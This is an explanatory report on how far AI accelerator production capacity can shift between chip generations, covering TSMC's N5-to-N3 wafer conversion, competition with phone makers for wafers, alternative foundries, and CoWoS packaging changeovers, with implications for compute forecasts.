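# How fungible AI chip production is across chip generations, and what that means for compute forecasts

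## What goes into an AI chip, and what would make its production capacity fungible?

AI accelerators are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running neural networks. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design the leading ones but don't own factories that could make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, produces the computing silicon and assembles the chips, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. The designers release a new generation every year or two, each using somewhat different silicon, memory and assembly methods. When demand moves to a new generation, or a government bans one chip and allows another, only some of the existing production capacity can switch. The share that can switch affects forecasts of the world's computing power, estimates of what a country gives up by exporting a chip, and the prospects of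 any rule that caps computing power.

### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

Production starts with a wafer, a blank silicon disc 300 millimetres across. In a chip factory, or fab, TSMC builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, and the finished wafer carries dozens of identical rectangles called dies. The industry measures fab capacity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. A fab's generation of technology is called its process node. TSMC labels its nodes N7, N5, N3 and N2, and the labels no longer correspond to any length on the chip. The "4 nm" process is a refinement of N5, so the research group Epoch AI counts Nvidia's custom 4N and 4NP processes in the N5 family.

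A lithography machine can print at most about 858 mm² in one exposure, according to an article on the magazine platform Readly (2024). This maximum is called the reticle limit. The die of Nvidia's H100 is already 814 mm² (Nvidia, 2022), so a designer who wants much more silicon has to join two dies in one package. Larger dies are also more likely to have defects, which lowers yield, the share of dies that pass testing. Epoch AI gives a yield range of 50–85% for advanced nodes, with larger dies towards the bottom. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of the H100's size. At a yield of 70%, about 42 of them work, enough for 42 single-die chips or 21 two-die chips.

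The memory comes from other factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM dies, the same basic kind of memory used in computers and phones, stacked eight or twelve high and wired together vertically. The stacks sit beside the logic die because the arithmetic units would otherwise stand idle waiting for data. HBM has its own generations, including HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4, which differ in more than speed. According to Nvidia, HBM4's connection to the processor is twice as wide as HBM3E's. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four big designers' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

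Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory. TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring called an interposer. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes the H100's package as one processor die surrounded by six memory positions, five with working stacks and one with a dummy. CoWoS-S, the older variant, uses a single sheet of silicon for the interposer. CoWoS-L, introduced with Nvidia's two-die Blackwell chips, uses small silicon bridges set into a larger base. Epoch AI puts packaging yield at 95–99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat lower for CoWoS-L. A failed package is costly because the good die and memory in it are lost too.

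The steps after the wafer leaves the fab take about three months. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing the wafer and cutting it up, then about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and final testing. The memory has to be on hand before packaging begins. Epoch AI estimates that the logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold, with a range of eight to fourteen weeks, but it uses twelve and sixteen weeks elsewhere, so the figure is rough. It also excludes the time the wafer spends in the fab. If a fab switched products overnight, the old chip would therefore continue to ship for two or three months.

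Epoch AI works backwards from chips sold to the inputs they used. Running the same arithmetic forwards gives the number of chips that a set of inputs can produce:

N = p × min( W × D × y , C × K , H ÷ h )

Here N is the number of finished accelerators, p the packaging yield, W the number of logic wafers, D the number of accelerators whose dies fit on one wafer, and y the die yield. C is the number of CoWoS wafers, K the number of packages on each, H the HBM supply in gigabytes, and h the gigabytes of HBM per accelerator. The "min" matters most, because it means the input that allows the fewest chips sets the total. If packaging allows 100,000 chips and logic allows 130,000, another thousand logic wafers add nothing. A new chip design can change which input is the limit without any factory changing its output, since D, K and h are properties of the design.

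### Five chips compared

Designers state computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s); a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion FLOP/s. The figure depends on how many bits each number uses, because chips process shorter numbers faster. It also depends on whether the maker counts "sparse" operations, which skip zeros in the data and can double the figure. The table gives the dense rate, without this speedup, for 8-bit numbers.

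| Chip | Process node | Logic dies and area | HBM | Packaging | Speed (petaFLOP/s, 8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4N (N5 family) | One, 814 mm² | 80 GB HBM3 | CoWoS-S | 2 |
| H200 | 4N (N5 family) | One, 814 mm² | 141 GB HBM3E | CoWoS-S | 2 |
| B300 | 4NP (N5 family) | Two, each near the 858 mm² limit | 288 GB HBM3E | CoWoS-L | 5 |
| Rubin | N3P | Two, each near the 858 mm² limit | 288 GB HBM4 | CoWoS-L | 17.5 |
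| TPU v7 | 3 nm class | Two, together slightly above 858 mm² (estimate) | 192 GiB, probably HBM3E | CoWoS-S | 4.6 |

The speeds and memory sizes come from Nvidia for the H100, H200, B300 and Rubin, and from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* for Google's chip. Other entries are less certain. Rubin's node and packaging come from a Notebookcheck report that predates the chip's release. The TPU v7's area and memory type are outside estimates from The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*, which judged the area by eye from a photograph.

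Nvidia changed little except the memory between the H100 and the H200. The B300 stays in the N5 family and keeps HBM3E, but it uses twice as many logic dies, a different kind of packaging and twice the memory of an H200. Rubin keeps the B300's two-die layout and 288 GB of memory, but moves to a new node, a new generation of HBM and a larger package (about four times the reticle limit, compared with 3.3 times for Blackwell, according to Notebookcheck). A new generation can therefore change mostly one input or all of them at once. Google's TPU v7 uses the same class of wafer as Rubin and, if the estimate of its memory is right, the same HBM generation as the H200.

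Regulators and forecasters use two further units to add up these speeds. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. The H100's TPP is about 16,000, based on either 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 1,000 trillion 16-bit ones. An analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that the H100 and H200 were almost ten times over the export thresholds of the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the other unit, the H100-equivalent, to measure AI developers' compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total above 15 million H100-equivalents.

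A chip's value in H100-equivalents can depend on the number format used for the comparison. One B300 counts as 2.5 H100s. One Rubin counts as 8.75 in 8-bit arithmetic but only 4 in 16-bit, where Nvidia rates it at 4 petaFLOP/s, compared with 1 for the H100. A forecast that shifts production from Blackwell to Rubin can therefore differ by about a factor of two depending on the format.

### What "fungible" means for a factory

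Production capacity is fungible between two products, in the sense useful here, when its owner can switch it from one to the other with modest cost, delay and loss of output. No chip factory is fungible in the strict sense that money is, where any dollar can replace any other. Cost, delay and lost output can all be measured, and a switch that does well on one may do badly on another. People who argue about fungibility in AI chips also tend to conflate three separate questions.

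How easily factories can switch from one AI chip to another depends partly on what the two chips share. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) distinguishes "unit rivalry", where two chips use the identical part, from "capacity rivalry", where they use different parts made on largely the same equipment (roughly 70% or more of it). The H200 and the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, use the same eight-high HBM3E stacks, so Nvidia can put the stacks it buys into either chip without asking its suppliers to change anything. The B300 needs twelve-high stacks, so moving memory from the H200 to the B300 requires the memory makers to change their production mix, which they plan well in advance. Converting a wafer line from N5 to N3 is a bigger change because some of the machines differ.

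Fungibility also depends on whether accelerator designers can outbid buyers in other markets. This requires no change to the factories, because TSMC makes phone processors and AI accelerators at the same nodes. If Google offers enough for N3 wafers, TSMC can print TPUs on wafers that a phone company would otherwise have bought. How much capacity can shift this way depends on price and contracts. IFP reports that some customers have offered double the usual price for scarce leading-edge wafers.

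The last concerns whether many older finished chips can do the work of fewer new ones. That depends on software, networking, electricity and what the buyer wants to run, not on the factories. The evidence from the H200 is mixed. According to IFP, Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025 while customers waited for 3.6 million Blackwells. But cloud companies had rented out all the H200s they owned, at rising prices. The unsold stock also may not reflect weak demand, because Nvidia probably meant to sell those chips in China once exports were allowed, as Epoch AI infers from a Reuters report.

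Mixing up the questions leads to forecasting errors. Suppose AI's share of N3 wafers doubles in a year. A forecaster who thinks this happened because TSMC converted older lines will expect the growth to continue for as long as TSMC has older lines left. But if accelerator designers outbid phone makers for the wafers, the growth stops when there is nobody left to outbid. That may happen soon, since SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP, estimates that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

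Fungibility also depends on the time frame. In the short run, up to about a year, the fabs, tools and chip designs are fixed, but companies can still reassign identical parts, shift wafers between customers at the same node and adjust the product mix on a line that already makes both products. In the long run, they can design chips around whatever input is plentiful, convert tools and build new plants. How long this takes depends on the input. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a month at the end of 2025. Memory capacity is taking longer to expand. SK Hynix and Micron are building new HBM fabs, but IFP expects neither to reach mass production before 2027.

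### Who used the capacity in 2024 and 2025

AI chip designers' room to outbid other buyers depended on how much of the capacity they already held. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers (the N5 and N3 families) in 2024 and 2025, but most of the supply of the other components. Their share of HBM by value rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025, reaching 97% in the last quarter.

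Epoch AI's pages give different figures for the CoWoS share because they cover different periods. The 80–85% figure is for the period after the packaging shortage eased, when the share was 83%, 86% and 84% in the last three quarters of 2025. The share was 99% in the first quarter, so the figure for the whole calendar year is about 87%. A separate Epoch AI calculation gives "over 90%" because it compares the chips of 2025 with the packaging capacity that existed eight weeks earlier, in a window that opens around November 2024. That window includes the tightest months, and because TSMC was expanding fast, it has less capacity (580,000–625,000 wafers, against the roughly 640,000 that the calendar-year figures imply). The 87% figure is the right one for 2025 as a whole.

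The logic figures also vary. Epoch AI's methodology gives about 7% for 2024 and 10% for 2025, which is inconsistent with 11% for both years, and the calculation with shifted windows gives 12% for 2025. These differences don't change the contrast with packaging and memory.

All of these are estimates. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end figures. However, its estimate that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 is close to JP Morgan's 192,000. The shares measure capacity used rather than chips delivered, so they include some 600,000–700,000 H20s that Nvidia had built when the US restricted their export in April 2025. The H20 is a slowed-down Hopper chip for the Chinese market. The remainder covers designers that Epoch AI does not track, idle lines and error, and in late 2024 it also covered Chinese firms stockpiling HBM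 ahead of an export ban, so it is not a measure of spare capacity.

The four designers' chips already used nearly all the HBM and most of the CoWoS capacity, so the designers had few outsiders left to outbid. To make more accelerators, they had to wait for new packaging lines and memory output, or take capacity from one another or from their own older products. By contrast, roughly nine in ten logic wafers went into phones, PCs and other products, and Epoch AI concludes that the designers could have bought more by paying more, even though the lines were busy. It calls logic a "softer" constraint for those two years and expects it to tighten, since Rubin moves Nvidia's main product onto N3, where Apple alone probably used more wafers in 2025 than all four accelerator designers combined.

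## Can wafer capacity move from one process node to another?

Accelerator designers could still buy more logic wafers in 2025 because phones, PCs and other products used most of them. That has become harder in 2026 because nearly every large accelerator family is moving to the N3 node at about the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026) lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X, along with the processors and network switches that go into the same racks. TSMC could ease the shortage by converting its large N5 and N7 capacity, built for earlier chips, to N3. It has been converting some N5 capacity since 2024, but conversion costs money and takes wafers away from chips that still sell.

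### What changes from N7 to N2

A fab builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each one, machines deposit a material, coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film and etch the pattern into the material. The projection step, lithography, has changed the most. Older machines use 193-nanometre deep-ultraviolet light, and a fab has to expose a fine layer several times to draw lines much narrower than that. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can often draw such a layer in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

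TSMC's original N7 process used no EUV. N5 uses it for more than a dozen layers and N3 for even more, though the number varies between variants of the same node. Chiam and colleagues attribute the slow start of N3 partly to its first variant, N3B, which had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered. Its successor, N3E, has far fewer EUV layers and is cheaper. Google's TPU v7 uses N3E, while Rubin and Trainium3 use a later variant, N3P.

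N7, N5 and N3 use broadly the same transistor. Current runs through a thin vertical fin of silicon, and the gate that switches it on and off wraps around three sides of the fin. N2 replaces the fin with nanosheets, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). Nanosheets are flat ribbons of silicon in a stack, and the gate surrounds each ribbon completely. To make them, a fab has to grow alternating layers of two materials and then etch one away without damaging the other, steps that a fin process doesn't need.

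Most of the other equipment carries over, including the machines that deposit films, etch, clean, polish and measure. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that N7, N5, N3 and "even the future N2" have about 85% to 90% of their tools in common. He said conversion is "not free" but is much easier for TSMC because its fabs stand in large clusters. IFP's threshold for capacity rivalry was roughly 70% shared equipment, so by Wei's figure a Hopper or Blackwell chip on N5 competes for capacity with a Rubin chip on N3.

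Wei's figure isn't enough to work out how many N3 wafers an N5 line can produce, because he didn't say whether he was counting machines, types of machine or money, and two nodes can use the same type of machine to very different extents. Suppose, for illustration, that an N5 wafer needs 14 passes through an EUV machine and an N3 wafer needs 20. A set of EUV machines that can handle 10,000 N5 wafers a month could handle only 7,000 N3 wafers, even though every machine carries over. TSMC could restore the other 3,000 by buying more EUV machines, if it had room for them.

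### What TSMC has converted, and at what cost

On TSMC's April 2024 earnings call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that converting some N5 tools to N3 would lower the company's gross margin by one to two percentage points in the second half of the year. TSMC's revenue was then about $20 billion a quarter, so the cost would be roughly $200–400 million a quarter. Huang did not say how much of this came from new equipment and how much from output lost during the conversion.

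On the same call, an analyst asked whether TSMC would also convert N7 lines, which were then running well below their peak. Wei said TSMC had no solid plan to, for two reasons. Its N5 and N3 fabs are adjacent and connected, which makes conversion easier, and not every pair of nodes has that advantage. He also expected N7 demand to recover within a couple of years, as demand for the older 28 nm process had. The second reason did not hold for long. By July 2025, TSMC was using N7 capacity to support N5, because N5 capacity had become too tight, while converting N5 capacity to N3.

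"Supporting" and "converting" probably mean different things. When TSMC converts a line, it replaces or adds tools so that the line makes the newer node from then on. Support can be as simple as sending an N5 wafer through an N7 fab for the steps that the older tools can do. Chiam and colleagues describe a similar practice at N3, where TSMC moves certain layers to other fabs to free its N3 lines. This kind of support is quicker to start and easier to reverse than conversion, but the other fab's idle tools limit how much capacity it adds.

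TSMC went further in January 2026, when Wei said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company would convert N5 capacity to N3 "wherever necessary". In April, he said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that TSMC was converting N5 tools in Tainan, Taiwan, where its N3 cluster is, and moving work among N7, N5 and N3. It was also building more N3 capacity, although it had historically stopped adding capacity to a node once the node reached its target. Forecasters who extrapolate from how N7 or N5 levelled off will therefore underestimate N3 capacity.

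Conversion has also lasted longer than some observers expected. A Goldman Sachs analyst suggested in July 2025 that the move from N5 to N3 was mostly done. Fifteen months later, TSMC was still moving some N5 capacity to N3, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026), which cites Taiwan's *Liberty Times*.

TSMC has announced nothing similar for N2. Wei's 85–90% figure includes N2, but TSMC normally puts its newest node in Taiwan, close to its research staff, and the first N2 fabs are in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. These fabs are not next to the N5 and N3 lines in Tainan, so they lack the physical advantage that Wei described in 2024. N2 capacity is still growing quickly. In August, TechNode reported that it was heading for 100,000 wafers a month (*TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers*, 2026). TSMC is building this capacity from scratch, and on the company's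 January call Huang said that each thousand wafers a month costs substantially more to build at N2 than at N3.

### Where the extra N3 wafers come from

The most complete figures for N3 capacity come from Taiwanese press reports cited in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), a Korean news report from September. They show capacity rising from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by the middle of 2027. TSMC reportedly shared the expansion plans with its suppliers but has not published them. *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (TechNode, 2026) put capacity at 160,000–175,000 in the second quarter of 2026. A straight line between the year-end figures would give about 150,000, so either most of the growth came early in the year or the two reports count capacity differently.

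정 mentions both new fabs and converted N5 tools but doesn't say how much each contributed. The opening dates of the new fabs allow a partial split.

| New N3 fab | Volume production, as of October 2026 | How the plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | First half of 2027 | TSMC told investors of it in April 2026 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 | In April 2024 TSMC expected 2028 |
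| Tainan, second new fab | First half of 2028 | TSMC told investors of it in October 2026 |
| Kumamoto (Japan), second fab | 2028 | In April 2024 TSMC planned 6/7 nm and older processes there, by the end of 2027 |

The dates are from Evertiq, and the earlier plans are from TSMC's calls. No new fab reaches volume production before 2027, so the 50,000–60,000 wafers a month that TSMC adds during 2026 must come from buildings it already has. The first new Tainan fab can supply some of the further 30,000 added by mid-2027, but a fab takes a year or more to reach full output.

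Conversion alone probably doesn't explain the 2026 increase either. At the illustrative rate above, in which 10,000 N5 wafers become 7,000 N3 wafers, TSMC would have to give up 70,000–85,000 N5 wafers a month to gain 50,000–60,000 at N3. Its sales show no sign of a loss that large. N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2025 to 33% a year later, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but total revenue grew from $30.1 billion to $40.2 billion, so N5 revenue rose by about a fifth. N3 revenue rose by about two thirds.

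This evidence is weak because prices rose over the year, the revenue shares exclude packaging, sales lag capacity by at least a quarter, and TSMC's first Arizona fab added N5-family output. But if conversion had taken a large part of N5, revenue from the node would probably have fallen or stayed flat. It is more likely that TSMC converted some N5 lines, used N7 tools to replace them, added tools in existing buildings and got more wafers from the tools it already had. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 lines to run at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. Forecasters should be careful about projecting this growth forward, since there is a limit to how much TSMC can raise the output of existing tools.

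### Limits on conversion

The tightest limit is cleanroom space, the filtered halls that house the machines. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that TSMC had to build more of it before it could install more equipment, and that it would not be able to meet demand in full for the next two years. Conversion is attractive partly because it reuses existing floor space. Space still limits output, though, because N3 wafers go through more steps than N5 wafers, so the same output needs more machine time and usually more machines. Wei said on TSMC's April call that the company would also wind down two old fabs that process smaller, six- and eight-inch wafers and use the space to support leading-edge products.

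Wei's rule of thumb on that call was that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. Some of the dates in the table look faster, but TSMC can begin preparing a fab well before announcing it. The second new Tainan fab, for example, is due to start production about a year and a half after its announcement. TSMC's second Arizona building is a better guide to how long the later stages take. TSMC said in July 2025 that it had finished constructing the building, and it expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, two years later. It moved that date forward from 2028, so strong demand saved at most a year or so.

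The Kumamoto plan shows that an unfinished building is easier to adapt than a working line. TSMC originally meant to make 6/7 nm and older chips in its second fab there. By April 2026 it had switched the plan to N3, which delayed the start from late 2027 to 2028. TSMC lost no existing output because it had not yet installed any tools. Forecasts that permanently assign each planned fab to one node will miss changes like this, but only for capacity still a year or more away.

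A second limit is that N5 lines already make valuable chips. Blackwell chips come from N5-family lines, and Chiam and colleagues expected them to ship in higher volumes than Rubin throughout 2026, so converting an N5 line may take wafers from one AI chip to make another. Wei said in July 2025 that N5 was very tight because many AI products were still on 4 nm, and that they would probably move to 3 nm within two years. As those products move, converting N5 lines displaces fewer AI chips. If TSMC converts too early, it loses Blackwells before Rubin is ready to use the wafers, but if it waits, its N5 lines have fewer customers while N3 is in short supply.

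The third limit is that each chip design is specific to its node. Engineers lay out the transistors and wires according to that node's rules and use blocks of circuitry that TSMC has tested on that process. The photographic masks that carry the patterns are also specific to the node. TSMC cannot print a Blackwell die on an N3 line or a Rubin die on an N5 line. To move Blackwell to N3, Nvidia would have to redesign it, test it and order new masks. Wei told analysts in July 2025 that customers take one to two years to complete a new product design, and in January 2026 that they now start working with TSMC at least two to three years in advance. The designers of the N3 chips that fill converted lines in 2026 chose N3 around 2023 or 2024.

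Designers can move more easily between variants of the same node. TSMC plans to introduce A13 in 2029 as a slightly shrunken version of A14, the node after N2. On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei said A13's design rules would be compatible with A14's, so customers could reuse their circuit blocks. Refinements like this let designers gain a little density without starting again, but they don't let them use an older family's idle lines.

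Because of these limits, TSMC has to plan conversions several quarters ahead. It can convert N5 lines fast enough to keep up with accelerator designers' move to N3, and it has roughly done so. But it could not convert lines within a few months if demand for one chip suddenly jumped or an export rule made one generation unsellable.

### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

A foundry can shift capacity between customers much faster within a node than between nodes. TSMC can start a Rubin wafer in place of a phone wafer as soon as Nvidia has finished the design and the masks, though the accelerators still come out months later.

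SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting accelerators, the processors that run alongside them and networking chips. Phones and other processors take most of the rest. Chiam and colleagues modelled phones as using 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, or about 36,000 a month. Moving a quarter of these phone wafers to AI would be enough for about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs, if there were also enough memory and packaging.

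If N3 capacity averages 150,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027, these shares imply that AI's use rises from about 90,000 wafers a month to about 172,000. Of that 82,000 increase, about 50,000 comes from new capacity and 32,000 from other customers, whose wafers fall from 60,000 to 28,000 a month. The calculation mixes two sources from different months and treats capacity as output, so the numbers could easily be off by 10,000 or more. But it suggests that perhaps two fifths of AI's additional N3 wafers in 2027 would come from other customers. Those customers could not give up another 32,000 wafers a month in 2028, because they would have only 28,000 left.

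Price alone may not determine where the wafers go. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC the "kingmaker" among customers and say AI companies have clear priority, because their dies are large, their packaging is complex and their orders stretch over years. Wei disputed this on the April call, saying that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose" among its customers, though in July he also said it was working with them to balance the supply of different kinds of AI processor. TSMC has raised prices only moderately by the standards of a shortage. TechNode reported an expected rise of 15% for N3 in the second half of 2026, and Wei told analysts in July that sudden four- or fivefold increases would drive customers out of business. If TSMC rationed wafers only by price, prices would have risen much further. Allocation, long-term orders and phone makers' own decisions probably account for most of the shift.

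Phone makers have two reasons to use fewer N3 wafers. First, they already plan to move to N2, which frees N3 wafers without any conversion. Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is speeding up that move. According to 정, N2 capacity should reach 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 110,000 by mid-2027. Second, demand for phones is weakening because expensive memory raises their price. Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone makers would cut their 2026 forecasts from slight growth to a decline of more than 10%.

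TSMC's results did not yet show much displacement by mid-2026. Phones' share of its revenue fell from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 22% a year later, but phone revenue rose from about $8.1 billion to $8.8 billion because total revenue grew. Wei had said in January that TSMC mostly supplies high-end phones, whose buyers care less about memory prices. The revenue figures cover all nodes and include price increases, so they could hide a fall in N3 phone wafers. The 86% for 2027 is a projection from March 2026, and it depends on phone makers giving up wafers that, as far as the revenue shows, they were still buying.

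### Samsung and Intel

Designers who can't get enough wafers from TSMC can turn to two other companies at the leading edge, Samsung and Intel. Samsung makes logic chips for outside customers as well as memory, and Intel has opened its fabs to other companies' designs. Chinese foundries are not a realistic option for Western designers at these nodes because export controls cut them off from EUV machines. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which Tesla is also preparing for production at TSMC, and that it has entered Nvidia's supply chain for data-centre products. Intel has the backing of the US government, which gives American designers a political reason to place orders there.

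Wei said on the July call that customers can't quickly switch foundries. The designer has to learn the new technology, try it out on test chips, prepare capacity with the foundry and ramp up production, which he said takes "about five years". In January he had estimated two to three years to make full use of a new process and design a product for it, then one to two years to ramp the product up. That adds up to three to five years, so his July figure is at the top of his January range.

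Wei's estimate deserves some discount because TSMC gains if customers believe it. The steps it describes are real, though, because chip designs depend on the node. The Tesla chips suggest that a designer can shorten the delay by preparing the same product for two foundries at once, which means paying for much of the design work twice. On Wei's range, a company that began serious work with Samsung or Intel in 2024 or 2025 could have chips in volume between 2027 and 2030. One that starts in late 2026 because it can't get N3 wafers probably won't have them before 2029 or 2030. In 2027, the two foundries can therefore add only chips that customers have already designed for them.

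Elon Musk has proposed another source of capacity, a chip factory called Terafab. TSMC has begun discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's report on the company's October 2026 call. Wei said that various forms of cooperation were possible but that TSMC would have to operate the factory. On those terms, Terafab would add cleanroom space for TSMC's own processes, and customers could use it without learning a new process.

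## Can advanced packaging capacity move from one chip generation to another?

Accelerator designers can't use the extra N3 wafers that TSMC gains from conversion or takes from phone makers until the dies are packaged. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Wei said the company's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Packaging lines should be easier to switch between chip generations than logic lines are to switch between nodes, because they need no EUV machines and build no transistors. Even so, Nvidia's switch to a new kind of packaging in 2024 and 2025 took a year or more. Packages have also grown with each generation, so the same line makes fewer of them after a switch, even if the switch goes smoothly.

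### How CoWoS joins the dies

SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*, published in July 2023, describes the steps for CoWoS-S. TSMC first makes the interposer by etching deep holes into a blank silicon wafer, filling them with copper and building layers of fine wiring on top. Next it places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, heats the wafer to set the tiny solder joints, and fills the gaps with resin. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the wafer is about 100 micrometres thick, which exposes the copper in the holes so power and signals can pass through. Finally, it cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each one on a substrate, a board with many layers of wiring that connects the package to the server. The "CoWoS wafers" in capacity figures are these interposer wafers, each carrying many packages.

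The variants differ mainly in the first step. An interposer for an AI chip is larger than the area one lithography exposure can cover (the reticle limit), so for CoWoS-S TSMC has to stitch several exposures together into one sheet of silicon. The sheet is thin and can crack or peel as it gets larger, and in 2023 SemiAnalysis knew of no TSMC plans for CoWoS-S beyond about four times the reticle limit. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with organic wiring layers, which are cheaper but can't hold as many connections. AMD designed its MI300 accelerator for CoWoS-R, but SemiAnalysis believed it had to move to CoWoS-S because of warping and heat. CoWoS-L uses similar organic layers, with silicon bridges only where neighbouring dies need dense wiring. TSMC was already planning CoWoS-L packages of six times the reticle limit.

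Different packaging processes use many of the same tools. SemiAnalysis noted that TSMC could use idle fan-out lines, which package phone processors, for several CoWoS steps: depositing and plating metal, forming wiring layers, placing dies, moulding and grinding. CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L probably have even more in common, since both finish by moulding, grinding and mounting similar dies. To switch a line from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L, TSMC mostly has to learn to embed silicon bridges accurately and build organic layers around them.

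### Nvidia's move from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L

Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell is one example of how quickly packaging can adapt to a new chip generation. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, CoWoS-L yields were lower at first, and a change to one of the masks fixed the problem by late 2024. Yields kept improving through 2025. By the fourth quarter of that year, one Blackwell chip, the B300, made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales.

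Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed tight. This suggests that TSMC could not convert CoWoS-S lines to CoWoS-L within weeks, since it would otherwise have had little reason to let that happen. The evidence is indirect, though, and Nvidia may have wanted some of the CoWoS-S output for the H200s it hoped to sell in China.

TSMC could give some of the lines Nvidia left to Google, Amazon and AMD without converting them, because those companies still used CoWoS-S. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest they needed only a small part of that capacity. Google's use rose from 51,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 to 81,000 in 2025, and AMD's from 49,000 to 55,000. Together that is 36,000 more wafers, about a fifth of the 187,000 that Nvidia used in 2024. Amazon took some of the capacity as well, and Nvidia kept making Hoppers for much of 2025, but TSMC had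 to convert the rest or leave it idle.

New packaging lines probably mattered more than converted ones. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and is expected to be 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026, about seven times as much. TSMC could expand this quickly partly because it already had the space. In June 2023 it opened a packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, that SemiAnalysis thought could hold tools for up to a million wafers a year across several packaging methods. TSMC had no similar spare cleanroom space for N3.

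Switching adds cost through higher prices and scrapped parts. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000 and a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, though the difference reflects a more complex product as well as the cost of changing over. It also estimates that the components of an H200 cost $3,480, of which packaging is only about $430, assuming 28 packages per wafer. A failed package can therefore waste up to eight times what TSMC charges to assemble it. Each percentage point of yield lost during a changeover adds about $35 to the average cost of a chip like the H200, so a five-point loss would add about $175, or two fifths of the packaging charge.

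Switching packaging lines from Blackwell to Rubin should be easier because both use CoWoS-L, but TSMC still needs new masks and wiring for Rubin's HBM4 and larger package. NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that Rubin systems had begun shipping in volume in the third quarter.

Designers can also store silicon until packaging is available. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that Nvidia had ordered H100 wafers long before it could package them, and that TSMC kept them almost complete in a "die bank". This lets TSMC make logic dies in one quarter and package them in a later one. Storing dies doesn't help across generations, because a Hopper die fits only a Hopper package.

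### Fewer packages on each wafer

Packaging capacity is usually quoted in wafers per month, which doesn't account for the growth in package size. Epoch AI estimates the number of packages per wafer by laying out the dies and the HBM stacks, each about 11 mm square, and counting how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer. The same method gives rough figures for three Nvidia chips.

The H100's die is about 25 by 33 mm, with a column of three memory stacks on each side. With a 1 mm margin, the interposer measures about 49 by 35 mm, or twice the reticle limit. For Blackwell and Rubin, the package sizes reported by Notebookcheck (3.3 and about 4 times the reticle limit) correspond to squares roughly 53 and 59 mm on a side. The table assumes that 3 mm at the wafer's edge goes unused and that TSMC cuts packages out in a straight grid.

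| Chip | Interposer area | Packages per wafer | Assumed yield | Good packages from 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,700 mm² | 28 | 97% | 270,000 |
| B300 | 2,800 mm² | 16 | 93% | 150,000 |
| Rubin | 3,400 mm² | 12 | 93% | 110,000 |

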